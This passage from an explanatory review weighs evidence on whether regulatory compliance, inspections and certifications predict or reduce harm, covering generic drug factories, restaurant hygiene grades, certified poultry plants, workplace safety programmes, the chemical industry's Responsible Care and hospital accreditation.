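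The FDA treats where each drug is made as confidential, so the researchers extracted factory identifiers from a database of drug labels. They then used the FDA's approval numbers to link each drug to the adverse event reports.

The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drug companies, rejected the study in a statement reported by Deccan Herald. It objected to the adverse event data on the usual grounds of reporting bias, unproven causation and the lack of a denominator. It added that regulators from Europe, Australia, Brazil and elsewhere also inspect Indian factories, and that the share of FDA inspections of Indian companies that ended in the worst grade had fallen from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024.

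Besides his argument to the Senate about random errors, Ball can point to the finding that the gap was largest for older generics. He attributes this to cost-cutting, since prices and profits fall as a generic ages. If the gap came only from patients' suspicion of Indian drugs, there would be no obvious reason for it to grow as a drug ages.

The missing sales denominator is harder to dismiss, because matched drugs can be equivalent in design but sell in different quantities. If Indian firms sell more of the older, cheaper generics than their American competitors do, an analysis that did not adjust for sales would find the same pattern even if the drugs were equally safe.

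Even if the study is right about the drugs, it compares places and not compliance scores. The inspection grades of the factories play no part in the 54% figure. India has excellent factories and terrible ones, and the comparison does not show whether the harm came from the factories with bad grades. The Alliance's figures on falling numbers of bad grades don't settle this either, because they are evidence of safety only if grades predict safety. Nor do the FDA's own figures rank the two countries consistently:

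| FDA measure | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Average site inspection score, fiscal 2020 | 7.62 | 6.87 |
| Factories whose latest grade was acceptable, fiscal 2023 | 94% | 89% |
| Inspections ending in the worst grade, fiscal 2025 | 21.6% | 17.9% |

The first two rows fit the adverse event data, but the third does not. However, the inspections behind these rows are not equivalent. About half of the registered US sites make medical gases such as oxygen, and Ball told the Senate that Indian factories were much more likely to get the worst grade when investigators came unannounced.

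### How a bad grade can lead to a better year

*Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, by Wang, Ball and colleagues, studied a different outcome, drug shortages. It combined about 20 years of FDA inspection records with a university's shortage data. According to Koon (2025), *Study*, a news item from the lead author's university, factories graded Voluntary Action Indicated were 77.2% less likely to have a shortage in the next 12 months, and those graded Official Action Indicated were 96.4% less likely. Both figures are presumably relative to factories that got the best grade.

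Many people in the industry had feared the opposite, that a factory busy with repairs would make fewer drugs, and in 2016 the US Government Accountability Office found that bad inspection results were associated with more shortages. Wang thinks the two findings differ because badly run factories get worse grades and also break down more often, which reduces their output. A simple comparison therefore mixes the effect of the grade with the effect of the problems that led to it.

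To separate the two, the researchers used an instrumental variable. This is something that changes a factory's chance of a bad grade but has no other connection with shortages. In an invented example, the FDA assigns investigators to factories at random, and some are stricter than others. Strict investigators give bad grades to 40% of the factories they visit, and lenient ones to 20%. Over the next year, 8% of the factories with strict investigators have a shortage, compared with 10% of the others. The two groups were alike before the visits, so the difference must come from the extra bad grades:

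(8% − 10%) ÷ (40% − 20%) = −0.10

For every 100 factories, 20 extra bad grades prevented two shortages, so a bad grade cut the risk of a shortage by ten percentage points on average. This estimate applies only to borderline factories, whose grade depended on which investigator inspected them. It would be wrong if strict investigators prevented shortages in other ways, such as by giving better advice.

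A bad grade can prevent shortages by forcing a factory to make repairs. Suppose a badly run factory has a 20% risk of a shortage, and repairs would cut that to 4%. A fairly good factory has an 8% risk and, with a clean grade, changes nothing. The badly run factory was worse on the day of the inspection, but after repairs it has the lower risk over the next year. If repairs cut its risk only to 12%, the bad grade still prevents shortages, but a simple comparison would find more shortages at the badly graded factory. The Government Accountability Office and Wang's team could therefore both be right.

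Firms have a strong reason to make the repairs, because the FDA can refuse to approve new products from a factory with the worst grade. The FDA reviewed nearly 10,000 applications from fiscal 2024 and 2025 that required it to assess a factory. It turned down 12% of them, at least temporarily, because of concerns about a factory. In more than half of those cases, the factory already had the worst grade or was likely to get it.

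The direction of Wang's result is therefore plausible, but the size is hard to accept. Quality problems caused 62% of the shortages that began between 2013 and 2017, according to a government task force. In 2022 and 2023, they caused 40% of new shortages, and surges in demand caused another 40%. If repairs prevented every quality problem and had no effect on other causes, they would have prevented about 62% of shortages in the earlier period, not 96%. Better-run factories may also cope better with surges in demand, which would explain some of the difference.

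Inspectors' caution could also distort the figures. Gopesh Anand, another of the researchers, noted that inspectors who believe bad grades cause shortages might be reluctant to give them. If they spared factories whose drugs were already scarce, bad grades would go to factories with little risk of a shortage, and would appear to prevent shortages even if no factory fixed its problems. A valid instrument would remove this bias, so the finding depends heavily on the quality of the instrument.

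Some separate evidence suggests that inspections keep factories compliant. According to Eglovitch, Cuddy and colleagues found that compliance tended to be worse when more time had passed since the last inspection. They inferred that patients might have received worse drugs, but did not measure this.

### Practices above the legal minimum

The Medicine Maker's *Tightened surveillance inside the FDA’s quality enforcement report* says 93% of factories had an acceptable grade in fiscal 2024, so a hospital can't use grades to choose between most suppliers. The government's task force on shortages recommended a rating system so that the market would reward manufacturers for good quality management.

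The FDA's quality management maturity programme is a voluntary scheme that assesses how well a factory manages quality beyond what the law requires. Harouaka (2025), in *CDER’s Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Program*, describes mature factories as those that have successfully combined their business and manufacturing operations with quality management and new technology. The agency's proposed framework covers management commitment to quality, plans for keeping production going, technical excellence, an advanced quality system and employee involvement. An assessor might give credit to a factory that tracks small changes in tablet weight and corrects the machine before any tablet goes out of specification. An ordinary inspection would pass that factory, and would probably also pass one that waits for a tablet to fail and then investigates properly.

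Two early trials, completed in 2022, assessed eight US makers of finished drugs and seven foreign makers of active ingredients, all of them volunteers. The FDA concluded that the assessments could distinguish between levels of maturity. Later that year, its outside advisers voted 9–0 in favour of a programme, and in 2024 the agency tested a new assessment method on another group of volunteers. The first two trials tested whether assessors could rate factories, which is a necessary step, but 15 factories are too few to show whether highly rated ones have fewer recalls.

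The best evidence that maturity matters comes from an FDA-funded study of more than 200 factories by the University of St. Gallen and the data company Dun & Bradstreet. According to the FDA's summary, factories that followed more of the best practices also did better on delivery, measured by how reliably they filled orders, how often customers complained and whether they kept to normal delivery times. The agency calls the correlation high but does not give a figure.

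That correlation may partly result from how maturity was defined. Dealing with production bottlenecks early counted towards maturity, and it also helps a factory deliver more of its orders on time. Other practices that counted, such as using statistics to monitor production and fixing the causes of past failures, have a clearer connection with safe drugs. Of the delivery measures, only the complaint rate is likely to reflect defects in the product, and the FDA does not report a separate result for it.

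## Food: hygiene scores, certificates, contamination and outbreaks

Food researchers can compare inspection scores with outcomes that firms don't control. Health officials trace outbreaks of food poisoning and government laboratories test food for bacteria, whereas a drug company usually decides whether to recall its own product. Even so, studies of restaurants in three parts of the United States disagree about whether bad scores predict outbreaks.

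### Three studies of restaurants

*Results of routine restaurant inspections can predict outbreaks of foodborne illness* (Irwin, Ballard and colleagues, 1989) compared 28 Seattle-area restaurants that had a reported outbreak in 1986 or early 1987 with restaurants that had none. Each outbreak restaurant had two matches from the same health district, inspected at around the same date. At the last inspection before the outbreak, the outbreak restaurants averaged 83.8 out of 100 and the others 90.9. Restaurants with poor scores were five times as likely to have an outbreak. Those that had kept risky foods at the wrong temperature were ten times as likely.

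Cruz, Katz and Suarez (2001) found no such link for overall inspection results in Miami-Dade County, Florida. Only signs of vermin predicted outbreaks (odds ratio 3.3), and that result could have been luck. If researchers test 12 kinds of violation unrelated to outbreaks, there is about a 46% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The third study, *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004), analysed 167,574 routine inspections throughout Tennessee from 1993 to 2000. Scores were available for only 49 restaurants with outbreaks. These restaurants averaged 81.2 at their last inspection before the outbreak, compared with 82.2 for all inspections, a difference that chance could easily explain.

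### Why the studies disagree

All three studies had few outbreaks to work with, so a handful of restaurants could change the results. Suppose 10 of the 28 outbreak restaurants in Seattle had poor scores, compared with 6 of the 56 others. The odds ratio would be 4.6. If three of those ten had scored slightly better and not been classed as poor, it would be 2.8.

The gap in Tennessee may also be wider than one point. The outbreaks happened between 1999 and 2002, but the comparison scores go back to 1993, and average scores rose from 80.2 in 1993 to 83.8 in 2000. The outbreak restaurants scored 2.6 points below the 2000 average. If scores typically vary by about 10 points, an average for 49 restaurants has a margin of error of nearly three points either way. Jones and colleagues could have missed a modest gap, but probably not one as wide as the seven points in Seattle.

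Scores also varied widely between inspectors. Among the 190 Tennessee inspectors with at least 100 inspections, the strictest gave an average score of 69 and the most generous 92. Some may have worked in areas with better or worse restaurants, but county averages ranged only from 75 to 88. A change of inspector could easily move a restaurant's score by more than the seven points that separated the two groups in Seattle. Irwin and colleagues compared restaurants within the same district, which may have removed some of this noise.

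Many of the points had little to do with illness. The Tennessee form had 44 items, of which 13 were "critical", meaning that a violation was more likely to make someone ill. None of the 12 most common violations was critical. Inspectors most often cited dirty surfaces that don't touch food, and floors in poor condition. As a result, 44% of inspections with scores above 80 found at least one critical violation, while nearly 1,700 inspections with scores between 60 and 80 found none. If compliance matters because it controls particular hazards, a specific violation such as warm chicken should predict illness better than a total score, as it did in Seattle.

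A low score can also prompt repairs, as it can at drug factories. Tennessee restaurants that scored below 60 gained an average of 16 points at their next routine inspection. Part of that gain is probably chance, since a restaurant that gets an unusually strict inspector once will often get a milder one next time. But some owners may have fixed real hazards.

The type of germ also matters, according to *As clean as they look?* (Fleetwood, Rahman and colleagues, 2019). The Seattle outbreaks seem to have been mostly small ones in which bacteria produced toxins in food that staff had heated, cooled or stored badly. An inspector with a thermometer can detect these mistakes. A later study in Tennessee found that the most common cause there was norovirus, which a sick cook can spread even in a clean kitchen. In one US survey, 12% of food workers said they had worked at least two shifts in the previous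 year with vomiting or diarrhoea. But the type of germ can't be the whole explanation, because a study in Minnesota found that restaurants with norovirus outbreaks also had more violations.

More recent results are also mixed. Food Safety News' *Study assesses link between inspection results and outbreaks* (2022) describes a study of outbreaks from 2015 to 2018 that used inspection reports for 121 sites. Restaurants with outbreaks had done about as well at their last inspection as those without, but institutional caterers with outbreaks had done significantly worse. The last inspection had typically taken place more than seven and a half months before the outbreak, long enough for a restaurant to replace many of its staff.

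### Hygiene ratings and bacteria in Britain

Unsatisfactory food samples are much more common than outbreaks, so a study that uses them can be much larger. Fleetwood and colleagues compared the hygiene ratings of nearly 12,000 restaurants, caterers and shops in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with the results of more than 37,000 samples. The ratings run from 0 to 5, and 3 or above counts as "broadly compliant". The researchers took the ratings from one year and the samples from the next, so a bad sample couldn't have lowered the rating.

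In 2014–15, an average of 21.5% of samples from businesses rated 0 to 2 were unsatisfactory, compared with 15.3% from those rated 3 to 5. Samples from the poorly rated businesses were therefore 41% more likely to be unsatisfactory. These businesses also had 2.1 times as many outbreaks per year of operation as the others, although the researchers couldn't match every outbreak to a rating.

A rating combines three scores, two of which were better guides to contamination than the third. Bad samples became more common with almost every step down in the score for food handling, and with every step down in the inspector's confidence in the management. The score for the building's condition showed no such steady pattern. This supports the suspicion that Tennessee's inspectors deducted many points for faults that had little effect on the food.

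The British samples mainly measured general hygiene. In a smaller set of 7,115 samples with detailed results, laboratories found almost no *Salmonella* or *Listeria*, and most failures came from high total counts of bacteria or from a family of bacteria that can indicate faecal contamination. In that set, 9.1% of samples from poor businesses failed, compared with 7.2% from compliant ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Laboratories rarely tested for norovirus or *Campylobacter*, the most common cause of bacterial food poisoning in Britain. Officers chose what to sample during their daily work, so the results don't represent all food on sale.

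About 94% of businesses were broadly compliant, so even if the other 6% were twice as likely to have an outbreak, they would account for only about 12% of outbreaks. Fleetwood and colleagues estimate that bringing every business up to standard would reduce illness from eating out by 2.5% to 6.2%. This estimate assumes better compliance would itself prevent the illness.

### Do grades in the window prevent illness?

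In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows. Restaurants with bad grades risked losing customers unless they improved. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, diners responded to the grades, and hospitalisations for foodborne illness fell by an estimated 20%. That estimate became a common argument for publishing simple grades.

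*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the 20% figure did not hold up with better data and methods. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. A 2018 draft by Ho and colleagues used hospital records from 1983 to 2009, more than five times as much data, along with data on illnesses that doctors must report. The largest *Salmonella* outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California, and illness there would have fallen as the outbreak ended, whether or not restaurants displayed grades.

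The result can depend on the comparison group. Suppose that hospitalisations fall from 100 to 80 both in Los Angeles and in neighbouring counties, but stay at 100 in the north of the state. Los Angeles has improved by 20% compared with the north, but not at all compared with its neighbours.

The real figures followed a similar pattern. In a 2019 reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie stood by their conclusion, but reported that the fall in illness was pronounced only against central and northern California and was insignificant against the rest of Southern California. If the grade cards caused the fall, they must also have reduced illness in the neighbouring counties almost immediately. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) challenged that implication. The end of a regional outbreak is a simpler explanation.

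Results from New York City are more encouraging. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) compared the city with the rest of the state before and after the city introduced letter grades. From 2011 to 2015, the city's rate of *Salmonella* infection fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, compared with the previous five years, or about 24% over the whole period. But only one city changed its policy, so anything else that changed in New York around the same time could have caused some of the fall.

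Kim, Wildey and colleagues (2022), in *Foodborne Outbreak Rates Associated with Restaurant Inspection Grading and Posting*, compared local inspection agencies across the United States, using national outbreak reports from 2016 to 2018:

| Where the agency published results | Agencies | Mean outbreaks per 1,000 restaurants a year | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the restaurant | 8 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| Online | 36 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
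| Nowhere | 11 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The medians are much closer than the means, so a few agencies with many outbreaks account for much of the gap. The study did not adjust for agencies' funding, staffing or region, which may affect how many outbreaks they find. Agencies that received more complaints about food poisoning reported more outbreaks, probably because complaints help officials find them. An agency that reports few outbreaks may therefore have safe restaurants or may be missing outbreaks.

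In 2026, researchers at the universities of Minnesota and Helsinki reviewed the earlier studies. *Restaurant inspection data could help prevent foodborne illness and outbreaks* (McDill, 2026) reports that they found restaurants with outbreaks often had a history of violations in areas such as handwashing and cross-contamination. They also concluded that posting grades appears to improve food safety. The review presents no new outbreak data, so it can't resolve the problems with the studies it covers.

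A history of violations is also weaker evidence of outbreak risk than it may seem. *Foodborne Illness Outbreaks at Retail Food Establishments*, a report on 25 state and local health departments, found that 71.3% of establishments with outbreaks had a critical violation at their last routine inspection. Without the same figure for establishments that had no outbreak, it is unclear whether 71.3% is high. Critical violations were common even among the better-scoring restaurants in Tennessee.

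### Certified poultry plants

The outbreaks from peanuts and cantaloupes described earlier led people to ask whether private food certificates indicate safe food. *Signaling Food Safety* (Lim, Zheng and Ollinger, 2026), a US Department of Agriculture report, compared raw poultry from plants with and without certificates. It covered three private standards recognised by the Global Food Safety Initiative, an industry body whose members include large retailers. The two most common were Safe Quality Food (SQF) and the Brand Reputation through Compliance Global Standard (BRCGS). Certification requires a third-party audit, but the initiative's rules set no limit on bacteria in the finished product.

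The study measured outcomes with samples that federal staff took from 592 plants between October 2023 and March 2024. They tested 13,837 samples for *Salmonella* and 7,519 for *Campylobacter*. About 14% of samples from uncertified plants contained *Salmonella*, compared with about 7% from certified ones. Large plants were much more likely to have a certificate, and some products carry more bacteria than others, so the researchers adjusted for both. After these adjustments, poultry from certified plants was 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to test positive for *Salmonella*, which is a large difference given the 14% rate at uncertified plants.

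The unadjusted results varied by product:

| Product | *Salmonella* rate, uncertified | BRCGS | SQF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chicken carcasses | 15% | 3% | 3% |
| Chicken parts | 11% | 7% | 8% |
| Ground chicken | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Ground turkey | 17% | 26% | 8% |

More than a quarter of certified ground chicken samples still contained *Salmonella*. It was more common in ground turkey from BRCGS plants than in uncertified turkey, though the uncertified figure comes from only 103 samples.

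Certificates did not reliably predict *Campylobacter* rates. The rate at uncertified plants was 20.5%, and neither SQF nor BRCGS plants did significantly better. Plants with the third certificate, Food Safety System Certification 22000, had a rate 14 percentage points lower, but that estimate relies on about 20 samples from a few plants. Some treatments that plants use to kill bacteria may work better on *Salmonella* than on *Campylobacter*. Plants may also put more effort into controlling *Salmonella* because the government publishes rankings of plants based on their *Salmonella* results.

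Lim and colleagues don't claim that certification caused the lower *Salmonella* rates. All the plants, certified or not, already had to follow a HACCP plan under federal law. The study covered only six months and had no data on the plants before they were certified, so the safer plants may have been more willing to seek certification. Large customers may also explain some of the difference. Walmart, for example, requires its poultry suppliers to reduce *Salmonella* by 99.99%, and a plant that wants to sell to large retailers often needs a certificate too.

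If a supplier already has a good test record, a certificate seems to add little useful information for a buyer. Lim, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A course correction?*, studied raw chicken and found that certified plants had a *Salmonella* rate 3.2 points lower overall. When they compared plants with similar past performance, the difference was significant only in the worse half, at 3.4 points in the second-worst quarter of plants and 9.5 in the worst. If a supplier has a bad record, a certificate may be a sign that it is improving, or that its earlier results were partly bad luck.

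### Does a better audit grade mean cleaner meat?

Buyers also use audit grades to choose between certified suppliers. In *Essays on Food Safety Economics*, a 2023 thesis at the University of California, Davis, Yijing Wang tested those grades against two sets of federal records from 2012 to 2017. These showed how often meat and poultry plants passed government checks of sanitation and HACCP procedures, and how often their products passed tests for bacteria. The main sample included 851 plants with SQF certificates and 462 certified by the British Retail Consortium (BRC), whose standard later became BRCGS.

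Plants with better audit grades generally did better on the government's checks of their procedures, so the auditors were noticing some of the same things as federal inspectors. But Wang found no significant link between audit grades and the results of tests for bacteria. Among plants certified at SQF's level 2, for example, those with an A had a pass rate only about 0.2 percentage points higher than those with lower grades.

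This result is compatible with the later poultry study, because Lim, Zheng and Ollinger compared certified plants with uncertified ones, whereas Wang compared certified plants with each other. A certificate could help identify cleaner plants even if the grade on it doesn't. The grades also varied little, since more than 85% of BRC audits ended in an A or better. Government laboratories tested each plant only occasionally, so Wang could have missed a real but modest difference.

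Wang also found that plants' compliance with the government's sanitation rules rose slowly after they first gained an SQF certificate, but not after a first BRC certificate. Plants seemed to improve before later audits and slip back afterwards, although the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. Neither result shows a change in contamination.

These studies partly fill the evidence gap that Powell and colleagues noted in 2013, but they measure bacteria in the product instead of illness in the people who eat it.

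### Contamination since HACCP became mandatory

The effect of HACCP itself is harder to measure. Researchers can compare results before and after the 1996 rule, but they have no similar group of US plants that remained exempt. *Signaling Food Safety* reports that the share of young chicken carcasses with *Campylobacter* fell from 88.2% in 1994–95 to 25.4% in the year to April 2025. *Salmonella* fell from 16.3% in 2005 to 3.5% in that same year to April 2025.

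HACCP may explain some of the improvement, but the timing suggests that other changes mattered too. The *Salmonella* figure was still 16.3% nine years after the rule. In 2006 the Department of Agriculture proposed publishing plants' *Salmonella* results, and it adopted the policy in 2008. The figure then fell sharply, although Ollinger and Bovay (2020) found that publication had little effect on the worst plants. Retailers also became stricter, and plants adopted safer methods. At least part of the improvement may therefore have come from measuring and publishing outcomes.

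Research on individual plants gives HACCP only limited support. Wang, Ollinger and Bovay (2018) found that how well plants carried out HACCP and sanitation tasks had limited effects on their *Salmonella* test results. Because all the plants in the study had HACCP plans, it can't show how much contamination there would have been without the rule, but it does suggest that a few missed tasks only weakly predict contaminated meat.

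Illness has also not clearly fallen as chickens have become cleaner. Firestone and Hedberg noted in 2018 that the rate of *Salmonella* infection in the United States had not changed in 20 years. People catch *Salmonella* from many other foods, so infections from chicken could have fallen while others rose. The tests reported here also count a sample as positive whether it contains a few bacteria or millions, and a larger dose is more likely to make someone ill.

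### Why comparing states or countries doesn't help

Official figures on foodborne illness depend heavily on how hard each government looks for cases, so the simpler approach of comparing states or countries can't reliably show whether those with more certified plants have less illness. Reported outbreaks of stomach illness per million people differ more than twentyfold between US states, which is much more than the actual danger from food is likely to differ.

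Suppose two states would each have 1,000 illnesses per million people without certification. The first certifies most of its plants, which halves its illnesses to 500, and its health department records one in ten of them. The second certifies none and records one in 40. Recorded illnesses will be 50 per million in the first state and 25 in the second. Certification will appear to be associated with twice as much illness, even though it halved illness in the first state. If the second state had the better health department instead, certification would look far more effective than it is.

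Food is also often eaten far from where it is produced. A certified plant in Georgia may sell most of its chicken in New York, and any illness it prevents there will improve New York's figures instead of Georgia's. The same happens between countries, because many producers seek certification to export. Countries with more certificates may also be richer, with better refrigeration and cleaner water, and a comparison of a few dozen countries can't separate all these influences.

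Researchers would learn more by linking individual illnesses to the inspection records of the kitchens and plants that made the food. US agencies don't usually combine their inspection and illness data in a way that would allow this, according to Food Safety Magazine's account of the 2026 review.

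## Does requiring a safety process reduce accidents?

The studies of devices, medicines and food mostly test whether compliance predicts harm, not whether requiring a safety process or inspecting for it reduces harm. Some of the best evidence on the second question comes from studies of workplace injuries, because one regulator randomly selected some of the firms it inspected.

### Random inspections in California

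Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. They matched each inspected workplace with the one closest in number of employees in the same industry and region.

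The inspected firms later had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison firms and 26% lower injury costs. The published 95% confidence intervals seem to be on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. The inspections therefore probably prevented injuries, but the effect could be very small or fairly large.

Levine (2012) explained to Congress why the team counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that firms must keep. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order firms to fill them. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. A study based on logs could therefore make an inspection that reduced injuries appear to have increased them.

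The lower injury rates lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove firms out of business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Several older studies had found no link between inspections and injuries, but none had used random assignment.

The trial covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees in one state. About half of US workplace inspections follow a complaint or an accident, and those may have a different effect. The trial measured the effect of adding an inspection, not the effect of the safety rules, because the comparison firms had to obey the same rules. If the possibility of an inspection makes every firm more careful, the trial would not have measured that benefit.

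Air pollution inspections seem to have a similar effect. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) tracked about 17,200 US manufacturing plants over time and found that a plant's emissions fell by 15% on average in the four years after an inspection. The threat of an inspection had no effect by itself. Plants with more inspections had higher emissions, as one would expect if regulators target polluters. Because inspections were not random, the estimate would be wrong if plants tended to make other changes, such as replacing old equipment, around the time of an inspection.

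### A written programme that inspectors barely check

California also requires employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries, which is a form of management-based regulation. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, found that this requirement had a real but fairly small effect. According to Medical Xpress (2012), the lead author, John Mendeloff, thought the effect was small mainly because inspectors often did no more than read the document.

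Sometimes inspectors went further and cited a firm for failing to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate the causes of injuries. Average injury rates at those firms fell by more than 20% over the next two years, but only about 5% of inspections led to such citations.

Some of that 20% drop might have happened anyway. As Levine pointed out to Congress, a firm's injury rate usually falls soon after a sharp rise, whether or not an inspector visits. If inspectors focused on firms that had just had a bad year, a return to normal would look like an effect of the visits. Still, audit sceptics would predict this contrast, because a rule that requires a plan does little if the regulator checks only that the plan exists.

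### Do safety certificates make firms safer?

Firms can also adopt a safety process voluntarily and pay an outside body to certify it. The best-known standard was OHSAS 18001, the basis for the current international standard, ISO 45001. OHSAS 18001 required firms to have certain procedures for managing safety but set no limit on injuries.

Certified firms could have fewer injuries because certification made them safer or because safer firms sought certification. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found evidence of both in US records from 1995 to 2016. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To estimate the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared the changes in injuries and illnesses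 in each group (difference-in-differences).

In an invented example, certified sites go from 5 injuries per 100 workers to 3.6, a fall of 28%, while similar uncertified sites go from 6 to 5.4, a fall of 10%. Comparing only the final rates would suggest that certified sites are 33% safer. But if the certified sites had seen the same 10% fall as the others, they would have had 4.5 injuries per 100 workers, so certification reduced injuries by 20%, from 4.5 to 3.6. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated the same 20% reduction for all injuries and illnesses, and a 24% reduction for cases in which the worker had to change jobs or do restricted work.

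A Danish study published the same year found no such effect. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 that did not. The gap in severe accident risk barely changed. The adopters' risk was 14% lower two years before certification (95% interval 2% to 24%) and 15% lower three years after it (3% to 25%). The adopters may always have been safer, or they may have improved while preparing for their first audit. If they improved during preparation, a comparison that starts two years before certification could begin too late to show the benefit.

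McLeod and Macpherson (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification*, matched 14,377 firms in Alberta, Canada, that held a safety certificate called the Certificate of Recognition with 11,338 others. After certification, injuries that kept people off work fell by 14% more at the certified firms (12% to 17%). But disabling injuries, which in Alberta also include those that leave people at work on lighter duties, fell by only 3% more (0% to 6%). Some certified firms may therefore have become better at finding lighter work for injured staff, but not much better at preventing injuries.

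A smaller study in Ontario found a similar pattern. Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 certified firms with 310 others. Lost-time injuries fell by 28% more at the certified firms, but injuries without lost time did not fall relative to the others. "High-impact" injuries also fell by 20% more (3% to 34%), and giving injured workers light duties is less likely to explain that drop. The benefit was limited to construction and was largest in bigger firms. The researchers warned that the construction firms that sought certificates might have differed in ways they couldn't measure.

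Ontario later launched another voluntary programme, which gives firms a rebate on their insurance premiums for completing safety topics. Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, followed 1,680 participating firms and matched non-participants for up to four years. They found no clear effect on all lost-time injuries. When they excluded COVID-19 claims, injuries fell by 9% more among the first firms to join, and 11% more among later ones, than among matched non-participants. The programme seemed to work in manufacturing but not clearly in construction, which is roughly the reverse of the earlier programme's results. How well a programme suits an industry may therefore matter more than the kind of industry, or some of these differences may be due to chance.

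*The consequences of ISO 45001* found that certified workplaces in Korea differed from matched uncertified ones in safety leadership and worker participation, but not significantly in injuries and deaths.

Some voluntary programmes are even harder to evaluate because they admit only firms with good results. To join the US government's Voluntary Protection Programs, a firm must have an injury rate below its industry's average. Levine asked Congress to imagine that 100 average firms adopt the recommended methods and that the methods have no effect. After two years, some firms would have fewer injuries by luck, and only those could join. The members would then have low injury rates and would seem to have improved since adopting the methods.

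### Responsible Care, with and without outside checks

The US chemical industry's main trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a decade of falling public trust and the Bhopal disaster in India. All members had to adopt codes containing more than 100 practices in areas such as process safety and pollution. The codes set no limits on emissions or accidents. Each firm graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The programme did not require an outside check, and the association expelled no member for failing to comply during the programme's first decade.

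*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme using data from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. The researchers weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of other facilities of the same size and type. Firms with worse emissions were more likely to be members, and in the main analysis members improved more slowly than non-members. When the researchers compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant. The study therefore found no evidence that the programme reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that it increased pollution. King and Lenox suspected that some dirty firms joined to improve their reputation and then did little to reduce their emissions.

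They did not study accidents, which are too rare to reveal much about a single firm. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied accidents at 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, and found that membership in a self-regulation program reduced them. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, describe reportable accidents as those with at least one death or three hospitalizations.

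Because members of Responsible Care differed from non-members from the start, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used an instrumental variable, the method described earlier for drug shortages. Their instrument was regulators' pressure on a firm over pollution, which made the firm more likely to join. But this pressure could also affect accidents in other ways. For example, a firm under pressure over leaks might replace old valves, which could prevent both pollution and explosions. The estimated effect of Responsible Care would then include the effect of the new valves.

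If both studies are right, the firms' own interests may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the firm's equipment and injures its staff, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions, so a firm has more reason to act on good advice about explosions. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's argument that a firm will act on its own analysis when doing so saves it money.

In 2005 the association made third-party certification mandatory for members. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect on accidents in data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). But they could easily have missed a moderate effect. If 2% of facilities had an accident each year, the study's 10,315 records, mostly one per facility per year, would include about 200 accidents, perhaps 30 of them at member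 facilities after the change. Chance alone could move that number up or down by a third.

### Plans to prevent pollution

Some US states require factories to plan how they will reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) found that plants under such rules reduced the total weight of their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to prevent pollution at the source, for example by changing a process so that it needs less solvent. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted their programmes and also found that the programmes can affect toxic releases.

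Some planning laws, such as Massachusetts's, don't require a factory to carry out its plan. Factories may have acted on their plans anyway to save money on wasted chemicals, and because large factories must report their releases publicly each year, which lets regulators and neighbours see whether a plan has changed anything.

However, total weight is a crude measure of harm. A plant could cut its releases of a mild solvent by ten tons while releasing slightly more of a far more toxic chemical, and its total would still fall. King and Lenox's weighting by toxicity avoids this problem.

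### Accredited hospitals

To receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, US hospitals need either accreditation from an approved private body or an inspection by a state agency. About three-quarters pay for accreditation, mostly from the Joint Commission. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared accredited hospitals with state-inspected ones, using data on 4.2 million Medicare patients at 4,400 hospitals.

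Among patients with one of 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones. Among surgical patients, the death rate was 2.4% at both types of hospital. Medical patients at accredited hospitals were slightly less likely to return to hospital within 30 days (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated the state-inspected hospitals a little higher.

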